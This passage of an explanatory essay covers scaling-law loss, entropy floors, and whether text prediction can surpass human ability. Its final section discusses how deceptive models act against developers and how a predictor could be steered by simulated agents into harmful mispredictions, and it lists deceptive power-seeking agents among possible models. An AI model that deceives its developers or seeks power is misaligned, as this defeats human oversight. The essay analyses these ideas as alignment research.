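Closing that gap takes a much larger model as well as more text. When developers split compute optimally, the size and training terms both shrink as C^(−ab/(a+b)), where C is compute. The exponent is −0.178 in the refit and −0.155 in the published fit, so halving the distance to the entropy floor takes 49 times as much compute under the refit and 88 times as much under the published fit. Under the refit, coming within 1% of the entropy floor takes about 10^29 FLOP, spent on a model of 36 trillion parameters and 480 trillion fresh tokens.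 That is about 2,700 times the training compute of the largest Llama 3 model. Under the published fit, it takes about 10^31 FLOP. Both estimates lie so far outside the fitted data that only their rough scale is meaningful.

### A small model near its own limit

An overtrained model can be much closer to its model-size floor. The next table compares Chinchilla with a model of 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the size and token count of Llama 3 8B. The comparison is only an illustration, because Meta trained Llama 3 on different text and used a different tokeniser.

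| | 8 billion, published fit | 8 billion, refit | Chinchilla, published fit | Chinchilla, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size term | 0.178 | 0.173 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Training term | 0.072 | 0.032 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Distance above the entropy floor | 0.250 | 0.205 | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| Training term as a percentage of the model-size floor | 3.9% | 1.6% | 8.0% | 4.0% |

By the refit, the small model is within 2% of the lowest loss its size allows, so it is reasonable to call it nearly converged in that sense. It is still further from perfect prediction than Chinchilla, even though the small model took 22% more compute to train. Unlimited fresh text could lower its loss by at most another 0.03 nats, which would leave it about 0.17 nats above the entropy floor. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would have a loss 0.09 nats below the small model's current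 loss.

### Small models that were still learning

These distances are extrapolations, but some researchers have looked for convergence directly. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, count a model as converged if its loss stops improving even when plotted against the logarithm of the token count, or if the model starts to overfit. None of their models met either condition after 130 billion tokens.

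Clark and colleagues then trained their smallest model, with 15 million parameters, on four times as much text, or about half a trillion tokens. That is roughly 35,000 tokens per parameter, a higher ratio than for any model in the earlier table of released models. The loss fell by another 0.05 nats, and by 0.07 for a version with 512 experts. They concluded that convergence is the wrong criterion for language models trained on large, varied text, and that researchers should instead compare models at a fixed number of tokens.

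The 15-million-parameter model improved less than the loss formula predicts. For the same increase in tokens, the refit predicts a drop of 0.07 nats and the published fit predicts 0.09. Both fits come from larger models and shorter runs, so a mismatch is unsurprising. The direction of the mismatch agrees with Sardana and colleagues' finding that long runs gain less than short runs suggest. Very small models may therefore be closer to their loss floors than the formula implies.

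The experiments also cast doubt on Kaplan and colleagues' rule that an efficient run stops 10% above its converged loss. The rule follows from a formula in which the benefit of a larger model does not depend on how long the models train. In Clark and colleagues' runs, that benefit kept growing with training. They acknowledge that differences in setup could explain some of this, since they did not adjust for batch size as Kaplan and colleagues had. But if the formula is wrong, nobody can use it to infer a converged loss from an unfinished run.

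For larger models, the public evidence is mostly loss curves that were still falling when training stopped. OPEN-1B's training, for example, ended at around 250 tokens per parameter with held-out loss still falling. Meta reported that Llama 2's loss curves showed no sign of saturation. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) quote that remark in *Scaling with Collapse* and object that nobody has explained how to recognise saturation in such a curve.

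### Why a loss curve can look flat

A loss curve that falls as a power of the token count looks flat on a chart with linear axes long before it stops falling. Under the refitted constants, the last tenth of Chinchilla's training text lowered the loss by only 0.003 nats, which is too small to see on a chart that starts at an untrained model's loss of more than 10 nats. Training on ten times as much text would still lower the loss by 0.043 nats, about as much as being seven times too small raised the loss of the 10-billion-parameter model in the earlier comparison. A logarithmic scale for tokens makes the remaining slope much easier to see.

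The effect is stronger for overtrained models. Bergsma and colleagues derive the shape of the curve from the loss formula, assuming that a and b are equal and that the learning rate stays constant. Let t be the fraction of the run completed and v the number of times by which the run exceeds the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. The loss above E, divided by its final value, is then

(1 + v^(−a) × t^(−a)) / (1 + v^(−a)).

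If a is 0.35, the reducible loss of a compute-optimal run is 62% above its final value after a tenth of the training and 14% above it at the halfway point. For a run at 94 times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, like Llama 3 8B's, the figures are 21% and 5%. Such a run makes most of its progress early and uses most of its compute while the loss is falling slowly. Bergsma and colleagues saw this pattern in experiments with models of 111 million and 610 million parameters.

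The loss curve also flattens as the learning rate nears zero at the end of a run. Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) warn in *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* that this creates "the appearance of convergence".

A constant learning rate can produce a plateau of its own. Bergsma and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the loss is a smooth bowl and each batch gives a noisy indication of which way is down. On average, the height above the bottom of the bowl is

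(c₁/τ) × (1 − e^(−2t/τ)) + c₂ × e^(−2t/τ).

Here c₁ depends on the noise, c₂ depends on the starting point, and τ is the fraction of the run over which the optimiser effectively averages its updates. The second part disappears as the run moves away from its random start. The first part approaches c₁/τ, and noise keeps the weights bouncing around at that level. Lowering the learning rate increases τ and lets the weights settle at a lower loss, which is why loss curves often drop sharply near the end of a run. A plateau before that drop is caused by noise, and the floor set by model size may be well below it.

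The schedule also affects comparisons between models. Clark and colleagues trained models for three different lengths of time and found that the benefit of adding experts at a given token count depended on how far each run was through its schedule.

Automatic stopping rules can also end training before the loss has converged. Ivgi and colleagues trained networks of up to 85 million parameters to fill in hidden words on Wikipedia, and stopped each run when the loss on held-out text had not improved for 1,500 steps. Several networks stopped at a higher loss than the trend from the other sizes predicted. When the researchers raised the step limit, the loss started falling again and reached the predicted value. For the largest network, they raised the limit to 7,500 steps and still suspected that they had undertrained it.

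Sometimes a bug slows the improvement in loss. In one of Bergsma and colleagues' runs, the loss of a 1.8-billion-parameter model visibly rose only after 90% of the training. Comparing its loss curve with that of a 500-million-parameter model showed that the problem began at around 60%, when a restart on different hardware settings triggered a numerical error. Without the smaller model for comparison, the slow progress between those points would have looked like ordinary diminishing returns.

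### What does the constant E measure?

The distance from perfect prediction is the loss minus E, so any figure for it is only as reliable as the estimate of E. Researchers estimate E, which no experiment measures, by fitting a curve to the losses of models they have trained and extending it to an infinitely large model trained on infinite text.

The two fits to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs put the entropy floor at 1.69 and 1.82 nats. The difference between them is more than three quarters of Chinchilla's distance from the floor in the refit. Qin and colleagues, who trained smaller models on a different collection of text, estimate 1.35 nats, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 1.6. Some of the gap between their estimate and the other two is real, because some texts are more predictable than others. Some also comes from the tokeniser, because cutting the same text into fewer, longer tokens gives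 a higher loss per token. But the wide interval shows that small models give only a rough estimate of the floor. The estimate also depends on the length of the runs, as the sharp rise of E in Sardana and colleagues' successive fits showed.

The choice of formula can matter even more. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models of 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on computer code and fitted two formulas to the same losses. The usual three-term formula gave an E of 0.22 nats. A more flexible one, in which the benefit of extra text depends on model size, gave an E of zero. The flexible formula had a smaller average error (0.82% against 1.03%) and also predicted three larger runs better. Its fitted constants imply that a model of about 1.2 billion parameters could get below 0.22 nats with unlimited fresh code, which the three-term formula rules out for a model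 of any size.

Luo and colleagues suggest that performance may have no ceiling. But an entropy floor of zero, taken literally, would mean that a perfect predictor could foresee every variable name and comment. A more likely explanation is that two formulas can fit the available runs closely and still give completely different values when extrapolated to infinity.

An error in E also distorts the other fitted constants, so it affects the estimated speed at which loss approaches the floor as well as the estimated distance. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits the losses of six models, all trained on 300 billion tokens, with and without a constant for the loss that remains at infinite size. Leaving the constant out changed the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two.

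A model's loss does not show how far it is from perfect prediction. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that the loss on a word does not reveal how much comes from the model's error and how much from the real choice open to the writer. The model's confidence does not settle the question either, because a model can be calibrated and still predict poorly. A model is calibrated if the tokens it gives a probability of 70% turn out right 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) give the example of a predictor that ignores the context and always outputs the overall frequency of each token, which is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. They also tested ten Pythia models, a family with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and found that confidence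 and accuracy differed by less than 2 percentage points on average at every size.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also estimated the entropy floor for English web pages collected in August 2026, which they chose because few of the models could have trained on them. To compare models with different tokenisers, they divided each loss by the number of bytes of text (an English character is usually one byte). Their best fit across five model families gave a floor of 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.352. They cut the range off at 0.334 because DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already reached that loss, and the floor can't be higher than a loss a model has achieved. They call the uncertainty about the floor the most important limitation of their results.

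That cut-off suggests a more dependable method, which is to measure a model's distance from the best existing loss. A perfect predictor would do at least as well as the best existing model, so this distance is a lower bound on the model's distance from the entropy floor. The largest model in the Delphi family, with 9.7 billion parameters and 160 billion training tokens, had a loss of 0.446 nats per byte on the same web pages. It is therefore at least 0.11 nats per byte above the floor, or about 0.5 nats per token at 4.5 bytes per token. The refitted Chinchilla constants would put such a model only 0.33 nats per token above E. The two figures come from different texts, so they do not directly contradict each other, but the gap suggests that the true distances may be larger than the Chinchilla formula implies.

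For the best models, this method gives no useful minimum for the distance from perfect prediction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's distance could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.07 nats per byte, which is the gap between its loss and the bottom of the range.

### How unpredictable is English?

In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess the next character of a text from the characters before it, and used their guesses to calculate bounds on the entropy of English. He estimated it at about 1 bit (0.69 nats) per character.

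*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) explains that a language model's loss gives an upper bound of the same kind. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reduces books from Project Gutenberg to 26 letters and a space, then counts which characters follow which strings, without using a language model.

The table lists these estimates beside the values of E from scaling laws. The conversion from nats per token to bits per character assumes 4.5 characters per token.

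| Source | Text | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon (1951) | Printed English | about 1 |
| *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* | Books, letters and spaces only | 0.77 |
| E, published Chinchilla fit | Hoffmann and colleagues' training text | 0.54 |
| E, refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | The same | 0.58 |
| E, Qin and colleagues | A mixed training collection | 0.43 (0.32 to 0.51) |
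| E, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Web pages from August 2026 | 0.46 (0.38 to 0.48) |

The newer estimates are lower partly because they use more context. Shannon thought the entropy levelled off once a reader had seen about 100 characters. The character-counting method is limited to short contexts because it leaves out rare strings, and almost every long string is unique.

In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) tested where the loss levels off as the preceding text gets longer. They ran four open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on web pages, Wikipedia articles, poems and other texts. On web pages and Wikipedia, the loss kept falling to the end of the context, about 10,000 characters. Only the loss on poetry seemed to level off, at a much higher value.

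This could be a peculiarity of the models, so Scheibner and colleagues also searched for long-range structure in the text itself. They counted pairs of characters a given distance apart and measured how much knowing one helps predict the other. The relationship was very weak, but it was still present between characters thousands of positions apart.

If the decline continued forever, the entropy per character would approach zero, as the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg's reading of Shannon's data implies. The measured decline is much slower than Hilberg's and may well stop beyond 10,000 characters. Either way, the entropy floor depends on how much context the predictor can use. A perfect predictor that uses 2,000 tokens of context has a higher floor than one that uses a whole book, so "perfect prediction" is a definite standard only for a given text and amount of context.

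### What is left to learn

One explanation for why the loss keeps falling slowly instead of reaching a floor is that text draws on an enormous number of separate facts and skills, most of which come up very rarely. Hutter, in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), and Michaud and colleagues, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), developed theories of this type.

The argument works as follows. Rank the facts from most to least common, and suppose that the k-th fact matters for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+s), where s is a positive constant. Each fact that a model has not learned adds a fixed loss whenever it comes up. Suppose also that a model learns a fact once it has met it a certain number of times. After D tokens, it has then learned the most common K facts, where K grows as D^(1/(1+s)). The facts it has not learned account for a share of tokens that shrinks as K^(−s),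 so the remaining loss falls as

D^(−s/(1+s)).

The model may learn each fact suddenly, but the loss summed over all facts falls smoothly, as a power law. This decline has no end point because there are always rarer facts to learn. Each further gain also takes more text than the last, since the next fact comes up less often.

If each fact takes up a fixed number of parameters, the number of facts a model can store is proportional to its parameter count N, and the loss from limited size falls as N^(−s). The exponents in the loss formula should then satisfy b = a/(1+a). For the published Chinchilla fit, this equation predicts a b of 0.25, fairly close to the fitted 0.28. For the refit, it predicts 0.26, well below the fitted 0.37, so the simplest version of the theory fails on the better set of constants. Real facts are not independent, and learning one probably makes related ones easier to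 learn, which would let the loss fall faster with more text.

Evidence from code is consistent with the general idea. Luo and colleagues found that code models need far more text per parameter than models of ordinary language. Of three runs with the same compute, the one with 150 tokens per parameter had a lower loss than those with 20 and 424. They suggest that a model learns the common patterns of code early and then has to read a lot of repetitive material to learn anything new.

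Scheibner and colleagues provide more direct evidence of what models are still learning late in training. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and tested it at regular intervals. Its predictions after a short stretch of text soon nearly stopped improving, while its predictions after a long stretch kept improving throughout the run. Late in training, then, the model was largely learning to use distant context. Scheibner and colleagues think it might have been learning specific links between distant passages, or getting better at working out a document's overall topic and style.

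Longer context also helps unevenly. As the context grew, a rising share of tokens became almost certain, which accounts for about half of the fall in average uncertainty. The remaining tokens became only slightly easier to predict.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied which tokens remain difficult as models grow, by comparing models that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training text. Where such models disagree, at least one must be wrong. The researchers sorted tokens into six groups by how uncertain a separate seven-billion-parameter model was about them. As models grew from 14 million to 410 million parameters, disagreement fell quickly on the easy tokens but slowly on the hard ones, so the hard tokens made up a growing share of the total disagreement.

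Disagreement between the largest Delphi models accounted for only about 14% of their loss above the assumed floor of 0.334 nats per byte, and the models shared the rest. Disagreement was greater, in some cases several times greater, on chess games, folk tunes in text notation, chemical formulas and formal mathematical proofs than on web pages, so models that largely agree about ordinary prose can still have much to learn about specialised text.

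## Does the claim that text prediction can exceed human ability need a perfect predictor?

Three essays from 2022 and 2023 argue that a model trained to predict human writing can become more capable than the people who wrote it, based on what the model would have to learn if its loss kept falling. Since training stops with the loss well above the entropy floor, it matters whether their conclusion depends on reaching that floor.

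The pseudonymous writer janus argued in *Simulators* (2022) that if the loss on unseen text keeps falling, a model must in the limit learn every pattern in language, including common-sense reasoning and the pursuit of goals. janus left open whether existing methods could approach that limit, because some of the necessary predictions could be too hard to learn, or the text could contain too little information to make them. *The Limit of Language Models* adds that text reports experiments, measurements and events, so a good enough predictor would have to model the world behind these reports. The essay treats humanity's recorded knowledge as the least that such a model could learn, but concedes that people never write down much of what they know, and that a model's design and training data may keep it from the limit.

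The AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gave the best-known examples of text that is harder to predict than to write. One is a web page on which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The writer can multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633, but a model reading from left to right has to factorise 8,633 to predict what comes next. Multiplying is still easy when the product is hundreds of digits long, but nobody has a practical method of factorising a product that long on an ordinary computer.

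Another example uses a hash function, which quickly turns any text into a short string of random-looking characters. Anyone can write down a hash followed by the original text, but to predict that text from the hash, a model would have to crack the function, which is practically impossible if the function is good. Yudkowsky also mentions the results sections of scientific papers, prose that took its author hours to write, and people's mistakes, which are easier to make than to predict. In the most extreme example, someone makes up random words, and a powerful mind that has read the person's whole social media history gives the next one, "mongo", a probability of 20%.

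A perfect predictor would not do equally well on all of these. The product determines its prime factors, so the only obstacle to predicting them is computation. An experimental result or an invented word may not follow from anything the model has read. In that case, even a perfect predictor might not be able to assign "mongo" a probability of 20%. The examples with primes and hashes are therefore the strongest.

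### Why the task has no ceiling at human level

The essay supports two claims that need different evidence. The first is that nothing in the task stops a model from improving once it reaches human ability. The second is that training will produce a system that performs far above that level or thinks unlike people. Yudkowsky moves towards the second claim at the end, arguing that because the task is harder than being a human, it would be surprising if models ended up thinking as humans do.

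The claim requires only that a predictor with human abilities would have a loss above the entropy floor, and that closing some of that gap would take more than human ability. The lists of primes meet both conditions. A model that could factorise slightly larger numbers than people can would have a slightly lower loss, even if nobody could build a perfect predictor.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a model trained only on human chess games would learn to play like a human, and that the chess program Stockfish would easily beat it. Another replied that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If the game records name the winner first, a user can ask for a game that White wins, and a good enough predictor might then produce better play than any in its training data. But the model could also predict a White win by having Black play badly, so this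 method might not produce superhuman play.

### People and models at the same task

Experiments show that the loss can fall below the human level. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess the next token of web pages. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and even a model with 125 million parameters did better than every participant. Practice hardly helped. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

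Part of the gap may come from people's unfamiliarity with tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably.

Accuracy also differs from loss, which depends on the whole set of probabilities. Since nobody can give probabilities for 50,000 tokens, 54 people in a second experiment saw two candidates, the real next token and one proposed by a small model, and rated how likely each was to be the real one. The human loss estimated from these ratings was higher than that of GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. This estimate is rough, because participants had only eleven confidence levels and some found the scoring confusing. People who know what is likely but express it badly would seem to be worse predictors than they are.

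*Entropy of Ukrainian* (Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) compared people with language models on news articles published after the models' training cutoffs. It repeated Shannon's guessing game with 184 Ukrainian speakers, who each saw the first 70 characters of a sentence and guessed the rest one character at a time. Their guesses gave an upper bound of 1.20 bits per character and a lower bound of 0.60. The best model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.72.

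This result favours the model less clearly than it seems to. The exact probabilities a person assigns can't be worked out from the number of guesses they need, so someone could predict better than the upper bound suggests. The bound also depends on which sessions are included. Lavreniuk and colleagues left out the worst 65% because many volunteers had not tried hard. With all the sessions included, apart from a few outliers, the bound was 1.83, and with 80% left out it was 0.90.

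A model can predict text better than people without being more capable in general. GPT-2 predicted web text about as well as people or better, although people wrote far more coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all of them and benefits from knowing many facts and names. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model can predict better than people and still plan poorly.

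Models have nevertheless begun to predict differently from people. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reviews studies of how long readers spend on each word. People read predictable words faster, so a model that predicts as they do should forecast their reading times well. As models' loss fell, their forecasts of reading times improved up to a point and then got worse.

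Oh and Linzen attribute the divergence to memory. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion. Models predict proper names that depend on factual knowledge much better than readers do. They can also recall the exact wording of a passage thousands of words earlier. In some studies, restricting a model's access to earlier words made its predictions more like people's. This evidence supports a modest version of the claim that models will think unlike people, at losses that real models have reached, but it gives no reason to expect reasoning that people couldn't follow.

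### How informative is the difficulty of a task?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky on the Effective Altruism Forum. He agreed that in the limit models would become much smarter than people and would think in very different ways. But he expected AI to transform the world well before that limit, and what the systems that do so would be like is an empirical question.

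Christiano asked whether a model's most useful thinking is the computation it does to predict human text or the human reasoning it reproduces in that text. Suppose a user wants to know how a news story will turn out. The model can predict the outcome directly, or it can predict the step-by-step reasoning of a person considering the question. If the written reasoning leads to better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps from people. Christiano thought each approach was better in some ways. A nearly perfect predictor would gain almost nothing from copying, but we can't infer from this how a model far from perfect gets its answers.

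He also doubted that calling the models' task harder than being a human means much. A model can keep improving at prediction almost indefinitely, and existing models were far from the best possible loss. He thought that reaching the loss of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was probably much easier than doing what a human does at a human level.

When another commenter asked why difficulty should be uninformative, Christiano described a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in a sense is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. A player who ignores the encrypted move and chooses at random still wins a third of the time. If training produces a player that wins 33% of its games, we can't infer anything about its abilities from how hard perfect play is.

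Another reader defended the essay for correcting a mistake that people actually make. This reader had met skilled Google engineers who thought that models could not exceed human intelligence because people wrote the internet. They changed their minds when they heard the hash example. Christiano's reply is compatible with this, since he doubted only that we can infer much about the systems that training produces from the difficulty of the task.

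### Limited resources

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit made a related objection in the comments on the essay. Human brains also predict their sensory input, and without limits on resources that task is as difficult as predicting the internet. For example, a physicist analysing data from a particle collider needs a predictive model of a huge number of collisions. If a task with no upper limit doesn't make people arbitrarily intelligent, it doesn't make language models arbitrarily intelligent either.

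In Kulveit's view, people and models differ in the data they receive, how they are built and the limits on their resources. Both have to divide limited computation among many possible predictions, and a limited mind would waste effort trying to predict made-up words. Limited computation can also push a model towards human-like thinking, because the simplest way to predict people's systematic mistakes is often to imitate the process that causes them. Random mistakes are more like lottery numbers, which some people try to predict but never learn to.

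Yudkowsky answered that the comparison was with an actual human, not with a perfect version of the brain's task, and that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task". Kulveit objected that a task can be harder than another task but not harder than being a person. Even if each task has a required level of performance, the comparison gives no ranking, because GPT-4 predicts text better than people can but cannot do what a human does at a human level. A phone can store a random 50,000-digit number and a person cannot, but that doesn't make the phone more intelligent.

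Yudkowsky then narrowed his point, explaining that he wrote the essay to say "Nope" to people who think that training on human text cannot give a model abilities that humans lack. He agreed that the models' task is not harder in principle than the tasks humans evolved to solve, if both are done perfectly. Kulveit accepted the "Nope" but still thought that parts of the essay did not justify it.

Another commenter replied that developers change a model whenever it predicts badly, but nobody operates on a human brain when it does. Kulveit answered that the brain also adjusts itself after prediction errors. He asked readers to settle a famous open problem in computer science within five minutes for a million dollars, and argued that the hard task and large reward would not make them smarter. The worrying difference, he wrote, is that models, unlike human brains, multiply in size every few months.

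By the end of the exchange, the participants agreed that text prediction can demand more than human ability. They still disagreed about how much the difficulty of the task tells us about a model with limited resources, a question the loss formula lets us answer roughly.

### What a rare skill adds to the average loss

A skill lowers the average loss by the share of tokens it helps with, multiplied by the average reduction in loss on those tokens. Suppose the digits of prime factors make up one training token in ten million. This share is invented, but in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens it would still amount to 1.5 million. A model that cannot factorise might give each digit a probability of one in ten, for a loss of 2.3 nats per digit. Learning to factorise perfectly would then lower the average loss by 2.3 × 10^−7 nats.

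According to Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, Chinchilla could have got the same improvement from about 12 million more tokens of ordinary text, less than a thousandth of a percent of its training data, or from about 570,000 parameters on top of its 70 billion. If factorising needs more parameters than that, the model would predict text better on average by using them for something else.

More generally, let s be the nats that a skill saves on average and K the number of parameters it takes up. The skill is worth learning if it saves more per parameter than ordinary text does:

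s/K > a × A/N^(1+a)

The right-hand side shrinks as the model grows, because each additional parameter helps less with ordinary text. Larger models can therefore devote more parameters to rare skills. The table applies the condition to the factorising example.

| Parameters in the model | Most parameters that factorising could justify |
|---|---|
| 7 billion | 26,000 |
| 70 billion | 570,000 |
| 700 billion | 13 million |
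| 7 trillion | 280 million |

These numbers assume that training makes the best use of every parameter and that factorising helps with nothing else. The obstacle is greater for very large primes or good hashes, because no known method would fit in a model of any practical size, and a half-learned method may not improve predictions, so training would have no partial gains to build on.

A model could also have an extremely low loss without being able to factorise. According to the refit, a model within 1% of the entropy floor can still be 0.018 nats above it. That gap is large enough for the model to lack almost 80,000 separate skills that would each lower the loss as much as factorising. Only a predictor with a loss much closer to the floor would need all of them.

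Unlike factorising, general abilities help with many kinds of text. An ability that saves a tenth of a nat on one token in a thousand lowers the average loss more than 400 times as much as factorising does. Training could favour reasoning beyond human ability long before the loss approaches its floor if such reasoning is also useful across many kinds of text, but will favour it late or never if it mainly helps with rare puzzles.

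Experiments with small models support the idea that rare items compete for a model's limited capacity. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed web text with invented biographies of 320,000 people. When the biographies made up 20% of the tokens, each person accounted for about six tokens in ten million. A model of 70 million parameters memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. It began to memorise them when their share rose above about 30%. When the share was fixed, memorisation rose abruptly at a certain model size, and models above that size learned most of the biographies.

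Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack, since a model with limited capacity does best to store whatever lowers the loss most for the space it needs. The comparison also applies to simple reasoning, because they found similar jumps when the models had to learn to calculate the slope of a line.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, suggest a mechanism. They trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and added two artificial tasks, at rates from about a thousand examples per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. Small models learned a little from each rare example, but common text overwrote it before the next one arrived. Models also did worse when the researchers grouped the same number of examples into fewer batches with longer gaps between them.

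In a simpler system, Huang and colleagues proved that the best model of a given size keeps the features that reduce error the most, with each reduction weighted by how common the task is. A smaller model would therefore miss some rare tasks even with unlimited data. They did not test heavily overtrained models or models as large as today's best.

More passes over the same text may not help either. Xu and colleagues assume in their theoretical analysis that a model needs enough distinct examples to learn a rare skill, and that repeated text doesn't add to the count. Under that assumption, a model could miss some skills no matter how large it is or how long it trains.

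These results support Kulveit and Christiano's view of what training will produce. A very hard item appearing in the training text is weak evidence that a model will learn to predict it. But the experiments also show no special barrier at human ability, because larger models learn rarer and harder things.

### Great ability without a perfect predictor

Ability rises as the loss falls, but that does not tell us how quickly it rises. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay by the blogger nostalgebraist, describes an unfavourable case in which models gain most of the abilities that matter only when their loss is very close to the entropy of text. A model could then improve steadily for many years without gaining them. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader called near-perfect prediction too implausible to matter. Another replied that a system does not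 have to reverse hashes to be dangerous.

Another commenter described AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that good next-token prediction does not produce good long answers. If each token has a probability e of being a fatal mistake, an answer of n tokens has a probability (1 − e)^n of containing none. At one mistake per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of containing no fatal mistakes, and halving the error rate only doubles the length at which the chance is 37%. The calculation assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake, but others in the thread pointed out that models can check and correct their own work.

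The AI systems that solved open mathematical problems in 2026 show that great ability does not require reducing the loss as far as possible. Their training went beyond text prediction, so they do not show that lowering the loss on text would have been enough by itself.

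## Can a trained model's workings or goals be inferred from what would minimise its loss?

The loss depends only on the probabilities a model assigns, however it arrives at them. One network might recall a memorised phrase while another reasons about what the writer wants, and both could have the same loss on every token. Some researchers nevertheless work out what kind of system would have the lowest loss, or earn the most reward, and treat the answer as evidence about what training will produce.

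The inference can fail if training stops so far from the minimum loss that the model doesn't behave as an optimal predictor would, or if very different workings could produce the same optimal behaviour. The best-known arguments of this type differ in how close to its minimum they require the loss to be.

### Reasoning from the perfect predictor

Hubinger's *clarifying inner alignment terminology* calls an objective "outer aligned" if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is trying to do things that people would accept. For text prediction, such a model's loss would be at the entropy floor. Maximising the number of paperclips fails this test, because a perfectly trained model would be trying to make paperclips. Hubinger puts failures in which the model learns some other goal into separate categories. One of these is inner misalignment, in which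 the model runs its own search process for a goal that differs from the training objective.

Under this scheme, deception never counts as a failure of the objective itself. Hubinger argues that a deceptive model must act against its developers on some input, and that its answer to that input would not be optimal. This rules out deception only in a model that reaches the minimum loss, and only if the inputs include everything the model meets after its release. Hubinger uses the definitions only to sort possible failures by cause, and does not conclude that real training avoids deception.

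The definitions also don't specify how an optimal model works. Readers pointed out that a model receives only a finite number of inputs, so one that memorised the best answer to each would have a perfect loss. If such a model never counts as well-intentioned, no objective can pass the test.

Paul Christiano's argument about Solomonoff induction assumes that a predictor reaches the entropy floor and that it does so in a particular way. Solomonoff induction is an idealised prediction method that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program l bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−l), so each extra bit halves the weight. The method discards programs whose output contradicts the data and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest.

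Some short programs simulate whole universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu's summary of the argument, points out that very simple rules can produce rich behaviour, as in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off. Beings with preferences could evolve in such a universe. If they worked out that someone elsewhere was using the method to make important decisions, they could make their universe's output match the data so far, then change it when a wrong prediction would serve them. Christiano's example is a predictor that learns from a camera's recording. The true explanation of the recording is not especially short, because it must specify the laws of physics, where the camera is and how the camera turns light into bits.

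Such programs can do only limited harm, because each wrong prediction reduces their weight. If the shortest correct program has K bits, the method's total loss exceeds a perfect predictor's by at most about 0.69K nats, however much data it sees. If K were a million (an invented figure), the extra loss over 15 trillion tokens would average at most 0.00000005 nats per token, about three million times smaller than Chinchilla's distance from the entropy floor. But the total of 690,000 nats would still allow 69,000 wrong predictions that each add 10 nats, at moments chosen by someone else. More data would eventually use up this total, but K is uncomputable, so nobody can calculate how much data is enough.

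No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and no computable method can learn to predict every sequence that a program can generate. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed the second point with a simple construction. For any predictor that a computer can run, someone can write a program that runs the predictor, finds which of two symbols it rates as more likely, and prints the other. The predictor is wrong every time, even though a program generates the sequence. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) generalises this construction and questions whether the method is a useful ideal for machine learning.

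A trained network is much more limited still, with a fixed number of parameters and a fixed amount of computation per token. Gradient descent adjusts one set of weights instead of combining the predictions of all programs. A network could in principle learn to weigh hypotheses that contain scheming agents, but the argument gives no reason to think that lowering the loss on text would teach it to do so. The argument's main implication for trained models is that an almost perfect average loss does not guarantee good predictions when they matter most.

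### Reasoning from good but imperfect prediction

The argument that Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) make in *Conditioning Predictive Models* does not require a perfect predictor. They begin by acknowledging that nobody knows what a powerful language model does internally. The possibilities they list include a loose collection of rules of thumb, a simulator of individual people, an agent that tries to minimise its own loss and a deceptive agent that seeks power. They then focus on the possibility that the model predicts text by modelling the world that produced it.

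Hubinger and colleagues argue for this possibility on the grounds that what people write depends on their surroundings. A model that represented only the reporter, and not the events or other people involved, would predict a news report badly. They expect the model to represent a writer's immediate surroundings in detail and distant events only roughly, because additional detail improves the predictions less and less.

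This argument requires a model good enough that poor knowledge of the world would noticeably raise its loss, but it assumes none of the three floors. Knowledge of people, places and events helps predict a large share of all tokens. The conclusion is also modest, because a model could have this knowledge and use it in any of the ways on the list.

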